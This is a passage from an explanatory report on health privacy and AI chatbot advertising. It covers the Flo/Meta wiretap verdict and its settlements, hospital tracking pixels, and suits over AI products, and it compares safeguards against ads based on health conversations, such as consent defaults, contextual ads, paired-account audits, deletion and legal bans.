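Some press reports said that Meta recorded the date of women's last periods. Egelman's tests show that Meta didn't receive the date itself, but could have worked it out from the day of a woman's cycle. Cycles are normally counted from the first day of a period, so a woman on day 16 started her period 15 days earlier.

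The SDK also sent device and advertising identifiers, which Meta could use to match the answers to a Facebook profile. It collected these even from women without one. Flo used the data too, buying ads from Meta and defining two of its target audiences by events of the kind the SDK reported.

The users alleged that Google's SDK collected menstruation and pregnancy information in a similar way. Google settled two weeks before the trial, so the jury did not decide any claim against it.

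### Meta's defence

The jury reached its unanimous verdict in about three hours. Meta then called the claims against it "simply false" and pointed out that its terms prohibit developers from sending it health information, according to Dataconomy's *Meta loses privacy case over Flo period tracking app* (2025). Judge James Donato upheld the verdict in September 2025 and rejected each of Meta's arguments.

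Meta argued that it hadn't listened to anyone because users communicated with Flo, which then sent Meta a separate message. California law does treat repeating a conversation afterwards differently from recording it as it happens. But Donato found ample evidence that Meta's own code had captured users' answers in real time. If Flo had stored the answers and sent Meta a file a week later, Section 632 would probably not have applied. For the same reason, the customer lists that BetterHelp uploaded to Facebook would be hard to challenge under it.

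Meta also argued that users had consented, because its privacy policy said app developers could send it information about "how you use their services". Donato held that a reasonable user could find this too vague to cover her answers about pregnancy. Flo had also promised in its own policy not to share information about cycles, pregnancy or symptoms with other companies.

Another argument was that the conversations weren't confidential because users knew Flo was storing their answers. Donato held that a conversation loses protection only when people expect an outsider to overhear or record it. The ruling matters for chatbots because their users generally know that the company keeps their chats.

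Meta's most promising argument for an appeal concerns intent. MediaPost's *Meta Violated California Wiretap Law, Jury Finds* reports that Meta argued before the trial that there was no proof it obtained the data intentionally. California law requires that Meta either wanted to record confidential communications or knew to a "substantial certainty" that it would. The state's Supreme Court once gave the example of a birdwatcher who does not break the law by accidentally recording two poachers talking.

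The evidence against Meta on this point was considerable. A privacy manager admitted knowing by 2016 that the SDK might send health information. Meta received the name of every app that sent it data and could have cut off the health apps, but it did not restrict health information until several months after February 2019. Donato thought a jury could infer enough knowledge from this evidence. An appeal court might disagree, because knowing that the SDK might send health information is different from being nearly certain that it would.

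### Settlements, damages and the appeal

Google agreed to pay $48 million, Flo $8 million and the analytics firm Flurry $3.5 million to settle a privacy lawsuit, according to The HIPAA Journal's *Flo Health; Google; Flurry to Pay $59.5M to Settle Privacy Lawsuit (Updated)*. Flo settled the day before closing arguments, and Digital Health's *Meta found liable for using period-tracking data from Flo Health* (2025) quotes the company's statement that it admitted no wrongdoing.

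Shortly before Flo settled, Donato said during the trial that the users seemed to have "an insurmountable problem" with their additional claim under California's Confidentiality of Medical Information Act. Their evidence didn't appear to show that Flo was a health care provider, that its users were patients or that the data was medical information. Flo settled before he ruled on the claim, but his remark suggests that the law may also be hard to use against a general chatbot.

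The court scheduled a hearing on final approval for 29 October 2026. Law360's *Judge 'Put Off' By Atty Fee Bid In $59.5M Menstrual App Deal* reports that the judge said he would approve the settlement but cut the lawyers' $19 million fee request by 5%. If the lawyers received all the fees and expenses they requested, about $36 million would remain before administration costs, or roughly $3 for each of the more than 12 million women whose data was at issue. Only those who filed a claim will be paid, so each should get more than that, and Californians get a double share.

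Meta could owe far more, although the verdict against it covers only Californians. The users' lawyers estimated that there might be 1.6 million claimants, according to Bloomberg Law's *Flo Privacy Suit May Cost Meta Billions as Judge Backs Users (1)* (2025). At $5,000 each, that comes to

1.6 million × $5,000 = $8 billion,

which is the upper figure that Swift (2025), in *Google, Flo privacy settlement 'seems fine'*, reported that December. By August 2026, the estimate had fallen to $6 billion, according to Dinzeo and Swift (2026), in *Meta's litigation bill mounts; next legal hit could reach $6 billion*. That would correspond to 1.2 million women with one violation each.

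The final amount depends heavily on how many women come forward. Donato has ruled that he cannot award less than $5,000 for a violation. The users' lawyers have proposed that class members file claims, and if a tenth of 1.6 million did so, Meta would owe $800 million. Donato has pressed both sides to identify as many class members as possible.

Meta disclosed in September 2025 that it planned to appeal the Flo privacy verdict (Grande, 2025, *Meta Set To Appeal Flo Privacy Verdict As Users Seek Billions*). In August 2026, the damages were still only potential. The verdict doesn't bind other courts, as Bloomberg Law's *Meta's Health Privacy Trial Loss Spotlights Power of Wiretapping* points out. A ruling on appeal could bind them.

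### Trackers on hospital websites

Hospitals had installed similar tools on their websites. For *Facebook Is Receiving Sensitive Medical Information from Hospital Websites*, published in June 2022, reporters at The Markup tested the sites of Newsweek's top 100 American hospitals. On 33 of them, when someone clicked to schedule an appointment, Meta's pixel sent Facebook data along with the person's IP address. On one Cleveland hospital's site, the data included the doctor's name and "pregnancy termination", the search term the reporters had used to find her.

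The Markup also found the pixel inside the password-protected patient portals of seven health systems, where it sent details such as the names of patients' medicines and descriptions of their allergic reactions. These findings are more serious than those about public pages, and HIPAA's limits on trackers still cover portals after the *Becerra* ruling.

Many patients sued over trackers, and the largest hospital settlement came from Kaiser Permanente, a health system and insurer. In 2024, Kaiser told 13.4 million people that its websites and apps might have sent their information, including search terms from its health encyclopedia, to Google, Microsoft and X. It agreed to pay up to $47.5 million, or about $3.50 for each person notified, before legal fees. Sutter Health, in California, agreed to pay $21.5 million, and Advocate Aurora Health, in the Midwest, agreed to pay about $12.2 million.

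A hospital is harder to sue for eavesdropping than Meta is, because the patient was communicating with the hospital. The federal Wiretap Act generally lets one party to a conversation allow someone else to record it, unless the purpose is to commit a crime or another wrong. Patients have argued that this exception applies when a hospital sends their data to advertisers in breach of HIPAA, but judges have reached different conclusions and the settlements don't resolve the question.

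Meta also faces claims over trackers on hospital websites. A federal judge in California has certified four classes of Facebook users who say Meta collected their health information from providers' websites, according to Law360's *Meta Users Win Class Cert. In Pixel Healthcare Data Suit*. Certification lets them sue as groups but is not a ruling on whether their claims are right.

Such claims can fail if the data reveals too little. Law360's *Meta Beats Calif. Drivers' DMV Data Collection Suit* reports that another judge dismissed a suit over Meta's pixel on the California Department of Motor Vehicles website because the plaintiffs hadn't shown that Meta received anything personal or embarrassing. A chatbot user would need to show what a tracker captured. The title of a chat about HIV would be much stronger evidence than a record that she had opened the site.

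### Suits over AI products

The suits against AI companies raise similar claims, but the rulings so far are preliminary. In *Ambriz v. Google* (2025), people who had phoned companies such as Verizon sued Google, whose AI software had monitored the calls and helped the companies' staff respond. The callers relied on Section 631, California's wiretapping provision, which doesn't apply to a party to the conversation. Google argued that it was merely a tool of the companies that used its software. The judge let the case continue because Google was allegedly capable of using the calls for its own purposes, whether or not it had done so.

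Another federal judge in California took a similar approach in *Taylor v. ConverseNow* (2025), a case about an AI assistant that took orders for a pizza chain. Neither judge found that anyone had broken the law. Some judges instead ask whether the supplier actually used the data for its own purposes.

A suit filed in March 2026 is closer to the Flo case. A user of Perplexity, an AI search engine, alleges that trackers on the site gave Meta and Google access to people's conversations. The complaint is not primarily about health, but the same claim would apply to someone who had typed in her symptoms. In San Diego, a patient sued Sharp HealthCare in November 2025, alleging that it used an AI tool to record medical appointments without proper consent.

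### When the chatbot company is the other party

The Flo verdict rested on four main findings. The table shows how well each would apply to three ways a company might obtain a health conversation with a chatbot.

| What the jury had to find | Meta's tracker on a chatbot site | An outside AI firm running a hospital's chatbot | A chatbot company using its own chats for ads |
|---|---|---|---|
| The conversation was confidential | Probably | Probably | Probably |
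| Someone recorded it with a device | Yes, if the tracker captures the words | Yes | Yes, but the user normally knows |
| A party had not consented | Depends on the notice | Depends on the notice | Hard to show |
| The recording was intentional | Disputed | Yes | Yes |

A tracker on a chatbot site is the closest match. In some respects it would be an easier case than Flo's, because chatbot users write sentences and receive replies, while Flo's users mostly tapped buttons.

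The analogy is weakest for a chatbot company that uses conversations for its own ads. Section 631 and the federal Wiretap Act generally exempt a party to the conversation. Section 632 requires everyone's consent and can apply to a party who records in secret, but a chatbot usually shows users a list of their past chats, so they can hardly claim they didn't know it was keeping them. Choosing an ad based on a stored chat also uses an existing recording rather than making a new one. A user could argue that she agreed to the recording only to get an answer, but the law is about recording and does not clearly cover later uses.

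Eavesdropping law may therefore matter more to OpenAI when a clinic puts OpenAI's pixel on its booking page. OpenAI forbids advertisers from sending it health data. Meta's terms did too, but the jury could still find against Meta because of evidence that it knew what data it was receiving and could have stopped it. So a ban in a contract is a weak defence for a platform that accepts clinics as advertisers and doesn't check what their pixels send.

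California's settlement with Healthline suggests another way to challenge a company's internal use of health data. The state accused the health website of ignoring opt-out requests, and it also objected to the site sharing article titles that suggested a diagnosis. Someone who opens a guide for people newly diagnosed with multiple sclerosis may well have the disease, while someone who reads an article on its causes could just be curious.

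California argued that Healthline violated the purpose limitation in the state's Consumer Privacy Act by sharing these titles with advertisers, because readers would not expect it to. Healthline agreed to stop sharing such titles.

The purpose limitation restricts a company's own uses of data as well as what it shares, so a claim under it doesn't require an eavesdropper. California could try to use it against a chatbot company that chose ads based on users' health conversations, although the argument would be weaker if the company had clearly told users about personalised ads. Healthline's case involved disclosure to other companies and ended in a settlement, so it doesn't establish that the argument would succeed against purely internal use. Users can't bring the claim themselves, because the Act lets individuals sue only over certain data breaches.

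## Which safeguards could protect users

Lawsuits and fines mostly come after a company has misused health data. Safeguards could prevent the misuse, but some would reduce the revenue that helps pay for free chatbots.

### The case for ads

OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) argues that access to powerful AI will either widen opportunity or reinforce existing divides, and that ads let more people use ChatGPT for free or with fewer limits.

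This argument is strongest in health. Kwesi, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Concerns*, interviewed 21 American adults who used general chatbots for mental health support at least once a month. Ten said professional care cost too much or was hard to get for other reasons. One was a student with a part-time job who wanted a counsellor but couldn't pay for one. Another lived in a rural area with few therapists.

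Forrester's *What Consumers Actually Think About Ads In ChatGPT* polled 409 users of AI answer tools and found that 83% would keep using free versions that carried ads. Forrester expects only 6% to switch to a paid plan. In *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026), an economic model of chatbot pricing, ads can fund service for people who would otherwise go without, though consumers can do best when the number of ads is capped.

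So far, ads cover only a small part of OpenAI's costs. *OpenAI's New Business Model* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) reports that internal documents projected the company would lose $14 billion by the end of 2026. In August, ads were bringing in $1 billion a year, or about a dollar for each weekly user.

Advertisers may also be overpaying. Rijo (2026), in *ChatGPT ad visits earn shops $0.89 against $2.45 for Google search ads*, estimates that a click on a ChatGPT ad would have to cost about $0.26 to match the return on Google's ads, while one known advertiser paid $1.72. Deda (2026), in *ChatGPT shows ads on 1 in 4 commercial queries*, reports that SE Ranking ran its own ads in ChatGPT and got clicks on 1.3% of showings. At that rate, a thousand showings would earn OpenAI about $22 at $1.72 a click and $3.40 at $0.26. This comparison is rough because the figures come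 from different advertisers. But if prices fall, OpenAI will have a strong reason to improve its targeting, and users' past conversations are an obvious source of information for that.

### Hitzig's reply

Zoë Hitzig, an economist by training, spent two years at OpenAI working on how the company built and priced its models and on early safety policies. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI researcher quits over slippery slope of ChatGPT ads* (2026) reports that she resigned on 9 February 2026, the day the ad test began. DT Next's *OpenAI Is Making the Mistakes Facebook Made. I Quit* reprints her essay explaining why.

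Hitzig doesn't consider ads immoral and accepts that they can keep AI available to people who can't pay. Her objection is that people told ChatGPT about their medical fears and relationships partly because they thought it had no ulterior agenda. She expected the first ads to follow OpenAI's principles but feared that later ones wouldn't, because advertising gives the company strong incentives to override its own rules. She points out that Facebook once promised users a vote on policy changes and later dropped the votes.

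Her prediction has been partly right. OpenAI changed its ad rules four times between March and August, according to Search Engine Journal, and it now allows ads beside some medical questions. OpenAI could answer that it said from the start it would expand as its safeguards matured. It has also kept its promise about the format. Communicate Online's *ChatGPT's first Ads reveal who is seeing them* reports that researchers who collected 3,602 ChatGPT ads found them clearly separated from the answers.

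Hitzig calls the choice between ads and exclusion a false one, and proposes three alternatives.

One possible safeguard is a cross-subsidy. Business customers, such as a property website that uses AI to write its listings, would pay a surcharge to fund free access for everyone else. American telecom carriers already pay into a fund that keeps phone and broadband service affordable in rural areas and for poorer households. The surcharge would need to raise only about a dollar per user each year to replace ChatGPT's ad revenue at August's rate, though OpenAI presumably expects ads to earn much more in future. A company that added the surcharge alone could lose business customers to its rivals, so a law would probably need to require every AI company to add it.

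Hitzig's second proposal keeps ads but gives an independent board binding power over which conversations a company may use for advertising. The board would include representatives of users and decide what counts as a major policy change. Such a board could have ruled on whether OpenAI could drop conversations from its promise about synced data. Her precedents include Meta's Oversight Board and the worker representatives on German supervisory boards, though she notes that critics doubt the Oversight Board's effectiveness.

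Finally, a trust or cooperative with a legal duty to act in users' interests could control their data. Members of MIDATA, a Swiss cooperative, store their health data on an encrypted platform and decide case by case whether researchers may use it. This would be harder with a chatbot, which has to read users' messages to answer them. Members also couldn't approve each ad auction, so they would have to vote on general rules.

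### How the safeguards compare

Other safeguards limit what a company can do with a conversation, no matter who pays for the service. The table shows how eight of them apply to the woman who asked a chatbot about her stiff fingers.

| Safeguard | Stops an arthritis ad beside her question? | Stops a supplement ad three weeks later? | Keeps the conversation out of court? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalisation only with consent | No | Yes, unless she agrees | No |
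| Contextual ads only | No | Yes | No |
| No ads in health conversations | Yes, if the filter works | No | No |
| Health data kept apart from the ad system | If software recognises the topic | If software recognises the topic | No |
| Deletion after 30 days | No | No | Yes, once the company has deleted it |
| Legal ban on using health data for ads | Yes, if it covers contextual ads | Yes, if the company obeys | No |
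| Outside audits | Can only expose it | Can only expose it | No |
| A service without ads | Yes | Yes | No |

### Consent and settings

Consent respects the wishes of people who want health ads, but it works only if users know what they are agreeing to. Many of the 21 people Kwesi and colleagues interviewed in August and September 2024 did not know this. Seven believed that HIPAA or similar rules protected their conversations, and seventeen had only a vague idea of how companies stored or used what they typed. Thirteen never read privacy policies, and only five had tried to.

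Ten participants tried to protect themselves, mostly by leaving out identifying details. A woman aged 65 or older asked the chatbot for a story about a 65-year-old woman so she could discuss her own troubles as if they were the character's. A filter that treated fiction as harmless would have allowed ads beside her conversation.

The other 11 took no precautions. Seven of them recognised that sharing might harm them but cared more about immediate relief. Five thought precautions were pointless. None of the 21 wanted to stop using their chatbot, which suggests that many people in distress would click "agree" on almost any terms to get an answer.

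The sample was small and came from Prolific, a website that recruits paid research participants, so it can't show how common these beliefs are. Larger surveys of internet users have found similar beliefs. Kwesi and colleagues cite one in which 75% of people wrongly believed that a website with a privacy policy doesn't share their information with other companies.

Few people read policies, so the default setting matters a great deal. Kwesi and colleagues review research which found that the vast majority of people never change their privacy settings. If 5% of a million users changed the default, 950,000 would get personalised ads if personalisation started on, compared with 50,000 if it started off. Help Net Security describes a ChatGPT notice that requires users to accept or decline, rather than choosing a default for them. OpenAI hasn't said how many people accept.

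ChatGPT's free version without ads has lower limits and, according to OpenAI, can lack deep research, a tool that writes long, sourced reports and could be useful to someone with a complicated illness. When its users reach their message limit, ChatGPT may offer to turn ads back on, and someone in the middle of a health problem would find that offer hard to refuse. Temporary Chats are a better option for a single health question, since they carry no ads and don't use or update ChatGPT's memory, but the user has to think of this before typing. As one interviewee said, "someone in crisis isn't going to stop and think to enable a VPN".

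Nine participants wanted chatbots to detect when a conversation turned to mental health and then offer more privacy. A company could go further and exclude such conversations from advertising unless the user chose otherwise. This default would protect people who never open their settings, but it would depend on the same imperfect software that filters ads.

### Contextual ads and ad-free health conversations

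A company that used only contextual ads would have no reason to keep an advertising profile. It could still show an arthritis ad beside a question about arthritis, and an advertiser could still guess why someone had clicked.

Companies might lose fairly little by giving up user profiles for health ads. Deda reports that only 5% of the ads on SE Ranking's healthcare prompts were off-topic, compared with about 14% across all subjects. Advertisers can apparently learn most of what they need from a shopping question about health. However, SE Ranking measured whether the ads matched the prompts, not whether they led to sales.

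A rule against ads in health conversations would cover most of what the other rule misses, and vice versa. With both rules in place, health data could affect an ad only if the filter failed to detect it.

The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights doubts that a chatbot can reliably identify sensitive topics in billions of personal questions, but even an imperfect filter protects many people. Commercial pressure may be a bigger threat to the rule. *WebMD Ignite Introduces ChatGPT Advertising Offering for Health Systems* (Pennic, 2026) reports that WebMD Ignite launched a service with OpenAI in November to help American hospital groups advertise in ChatGPT. Hospitals' spending would add to OpenAI's incentive to define "sensitive" narrowly.

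### Keeping health data away from the ad system

A company can store health conversations, memories and synced data where its advertising software can't read them. This makes a promise not to use that data for ads harder to break, whether by accident or on purpose. OpenAI already separates its ads from the model that writes the answers, but its ad system still uses the topic of the conversation.

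Separation protects only the data that the company keeps separate, so it works better for hospital records than for symptoms that people mention in passing.

An auditor checking the barrier would first need a map of every place where information from a conversation ends up. These might include the chat log, memories, topic labels, click histories, backups and the data used to train the software that predicts clicks. The auditor should also test the map, for example by typing an invented disease name into test conversations and then searching the advertising databases for it.

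She would also need the access logs, which record each time a program or an employee reads a data store. They should contain no successful reads of health data by the ad system. To check that the logs are complete, she could make a forbidden request herself and confirm that the system refuses and records it.

Neither check would catch health data that crosses the barrier labeled as something harmless, such as a memory that someone avoids gluten. She would have to look at the ads themselves to catch that.

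### A test with paired accounts

Outside researchers can audit the ads in AI products, and they have already done so for ChatGPT with invented users. Emma Lurie, Ro Encarnación, Sorelle Friedler and Danaë Metaxa created 91 accounts that differed in income and race and held more than 127,000 conversations, according to Communicate Online. The odds of seeing an ad fell by about 2% for every extra $1,000 of household income, which compounds to a fall of more than half over a $50,000 difference. The researchers couldn't tell why, and their audit didn't cover health.

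A health version could run as follows:

1. Researchers create pairs of American accounts with the same age, location, plan and settings.
2. One account in each pair discloses arthritis in several conversations. The other has equally long conversations about something unrelated, such as gardening.
3. Some weeks later, both ask the same everyday shopping questions at the same time.
4. People who don't know which account is which mark each ad as health-related or not.
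5. The researchers repeat the test with personalisation switched off, which should remove any difference that comes from past chats.

The researchers should also include pairs in which neither account discloses an illness, to see how much ads vary by chance. *From Scroll to Sale* (2026), an audit of TikTok's ads, used duplicate accounts for this purpose.

Suppose that 2% of the ads shown to the gardening accounts are about health, and that the researchers want to detect a doubling to 4%. They accept a 5% risk of a false alarm and want an 80% chance of finding a real effect of that size. The standard formula for the number of ads each group must see is

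n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

where 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to those two choices, p₁ is 0.02 and p₂ is 0.04. This gives 7.84 × 0.058 ÷ 0.0004, or about 1,137 ads per group. The researchers would expect about 23 health ads in one group and 45 in the other.

The formula treats every ad as independent, but ads shown to the same account tend to resemble each other. Assuming each account sees 20 ads with a correlation of 0.05 between them, the researchers need 1 + 19 × 0.05 = 1.95 times as many ads as the formula gives, or about 2,217 ads and 111 accounts per group.

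The number of conversations the test needs depends on how often ads appear. In the audit by Lurie and colleagues, fewer than 3% of conversations produced an ad, and at that rate the test would need about 156,000 conversations. SE Ranking's shopping prompts produced ads 26% of the time, which would reduce the number to about 17,000. The table uses the 26% rate.

| Rise in the share of health ads | Accounts per group | Conversations in total |
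|---|---|---|
| 2% to 4% | 111 | about 17,000 |
| 2% to 3% | 373 | about 57,000 |
| 2% to 2.5% | 1,345 | about 207,000 |

A university team could therefore detect a doubling but would struggle to detect a small effect, so finding no difference would not prove that OpenAI ignores health memories. Invented users also have no purchase history and appear on no advertiser's customer list, so the test would miss ads that depend on either. If researchers tested 20 illnesses separately, they should expect about one false alarm even if health had no effect.

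A clear difference between the groups would show that a disclosure had changed the ads, but not how. The researchers would need the company's internal records to find out whether a memory, a topic label or a click prediction caused the change.

A health audit should count the ads people see, as the test above does, rather than the advertisers that follow the rules. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) examines a legal settlement that required Meta to apply a fairness system to a certain share of ads. Most ads reach few people, while a small number with big budgets reach many. A company could therefore meet such a target largely by applying the system to small advertisers.

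### Deletion and short retention

Deletion is the only safeguard in the comparison that protects a conversation from courts, hackers and future owners as well as from advertisers. If someone discusses her illness once a week for three years, the company will have about 156 health conversations on file, or about four if it deletes each one after 30 days.

Deleting conversations by a deadline doesn't prevent ads based on them before then, and it can't remove data the company has already shared. Users also lose the history that helps a chatbot give better answers about a long illness. A company could reduce this loss by keeping conversations for the user but setting a much shorter limit on how long they can be used for advertising.

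Users also have to delete the right data. OpenAI lets them delete their ad history and topics, which it removes from its servers within 30 days, but this does not delete their chats. If past chats can still inform ads, the system could presumably infer the same topics again. A court can also suspend deletion, as happened with OpenAI in 2025.

### A legal ban

A ban protects people who would agree to anything to get an answer, without requiring them to understand the settings. The European ban for online platforms applies even when users give explicit consent, whereas the FTC's orders bind only the companies the agency has caught. A ban also prevents patients from seeing targeted ads they would welcome, such as ads for clinical trials.

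Advertisers can also move to forms of promotion that a ban doesn't cover. The EU bans platforms from showing minors ads based on profiling, and *The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026) examined how the ban works on TikTok. Of the 1,346 ads the researchers detected across their test accounts, 543 were formal ads and 52 were videos whose makers disclosed the promotion. The other 751, or 56%, were undisclosed. A ban on using health data to choose ads wouldn't cover the nearest equivalent in a chatbot, which would be promotional web pages that the model reads and repeats as advice.

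### Services without ads

A service without ads doesn't have the incentive that worries Hitzig, at least while it stays ad-free. Forrester expects Anthropic's refusal of ads to be temporary. Ad-free paid plans also protect people who can afford them, but OpenAI's $8 Go plan carries ads, so users must pay more than $8 to avoid ads without accepting lower usage limits.

A government, health service or library could fund a free, ad-free chatbot for health questions. It would serve students who can't pay for a counsellor, but taxpayers would have to cover the full cost, which is probably far more than the dollar per user that ads bring in. The state might also hold people's questions about abortion, drug use or mental illness. Some people would trust the state less than an advertiser, so a public service would need to delete conversations quickly and strictly limit police access from the start.
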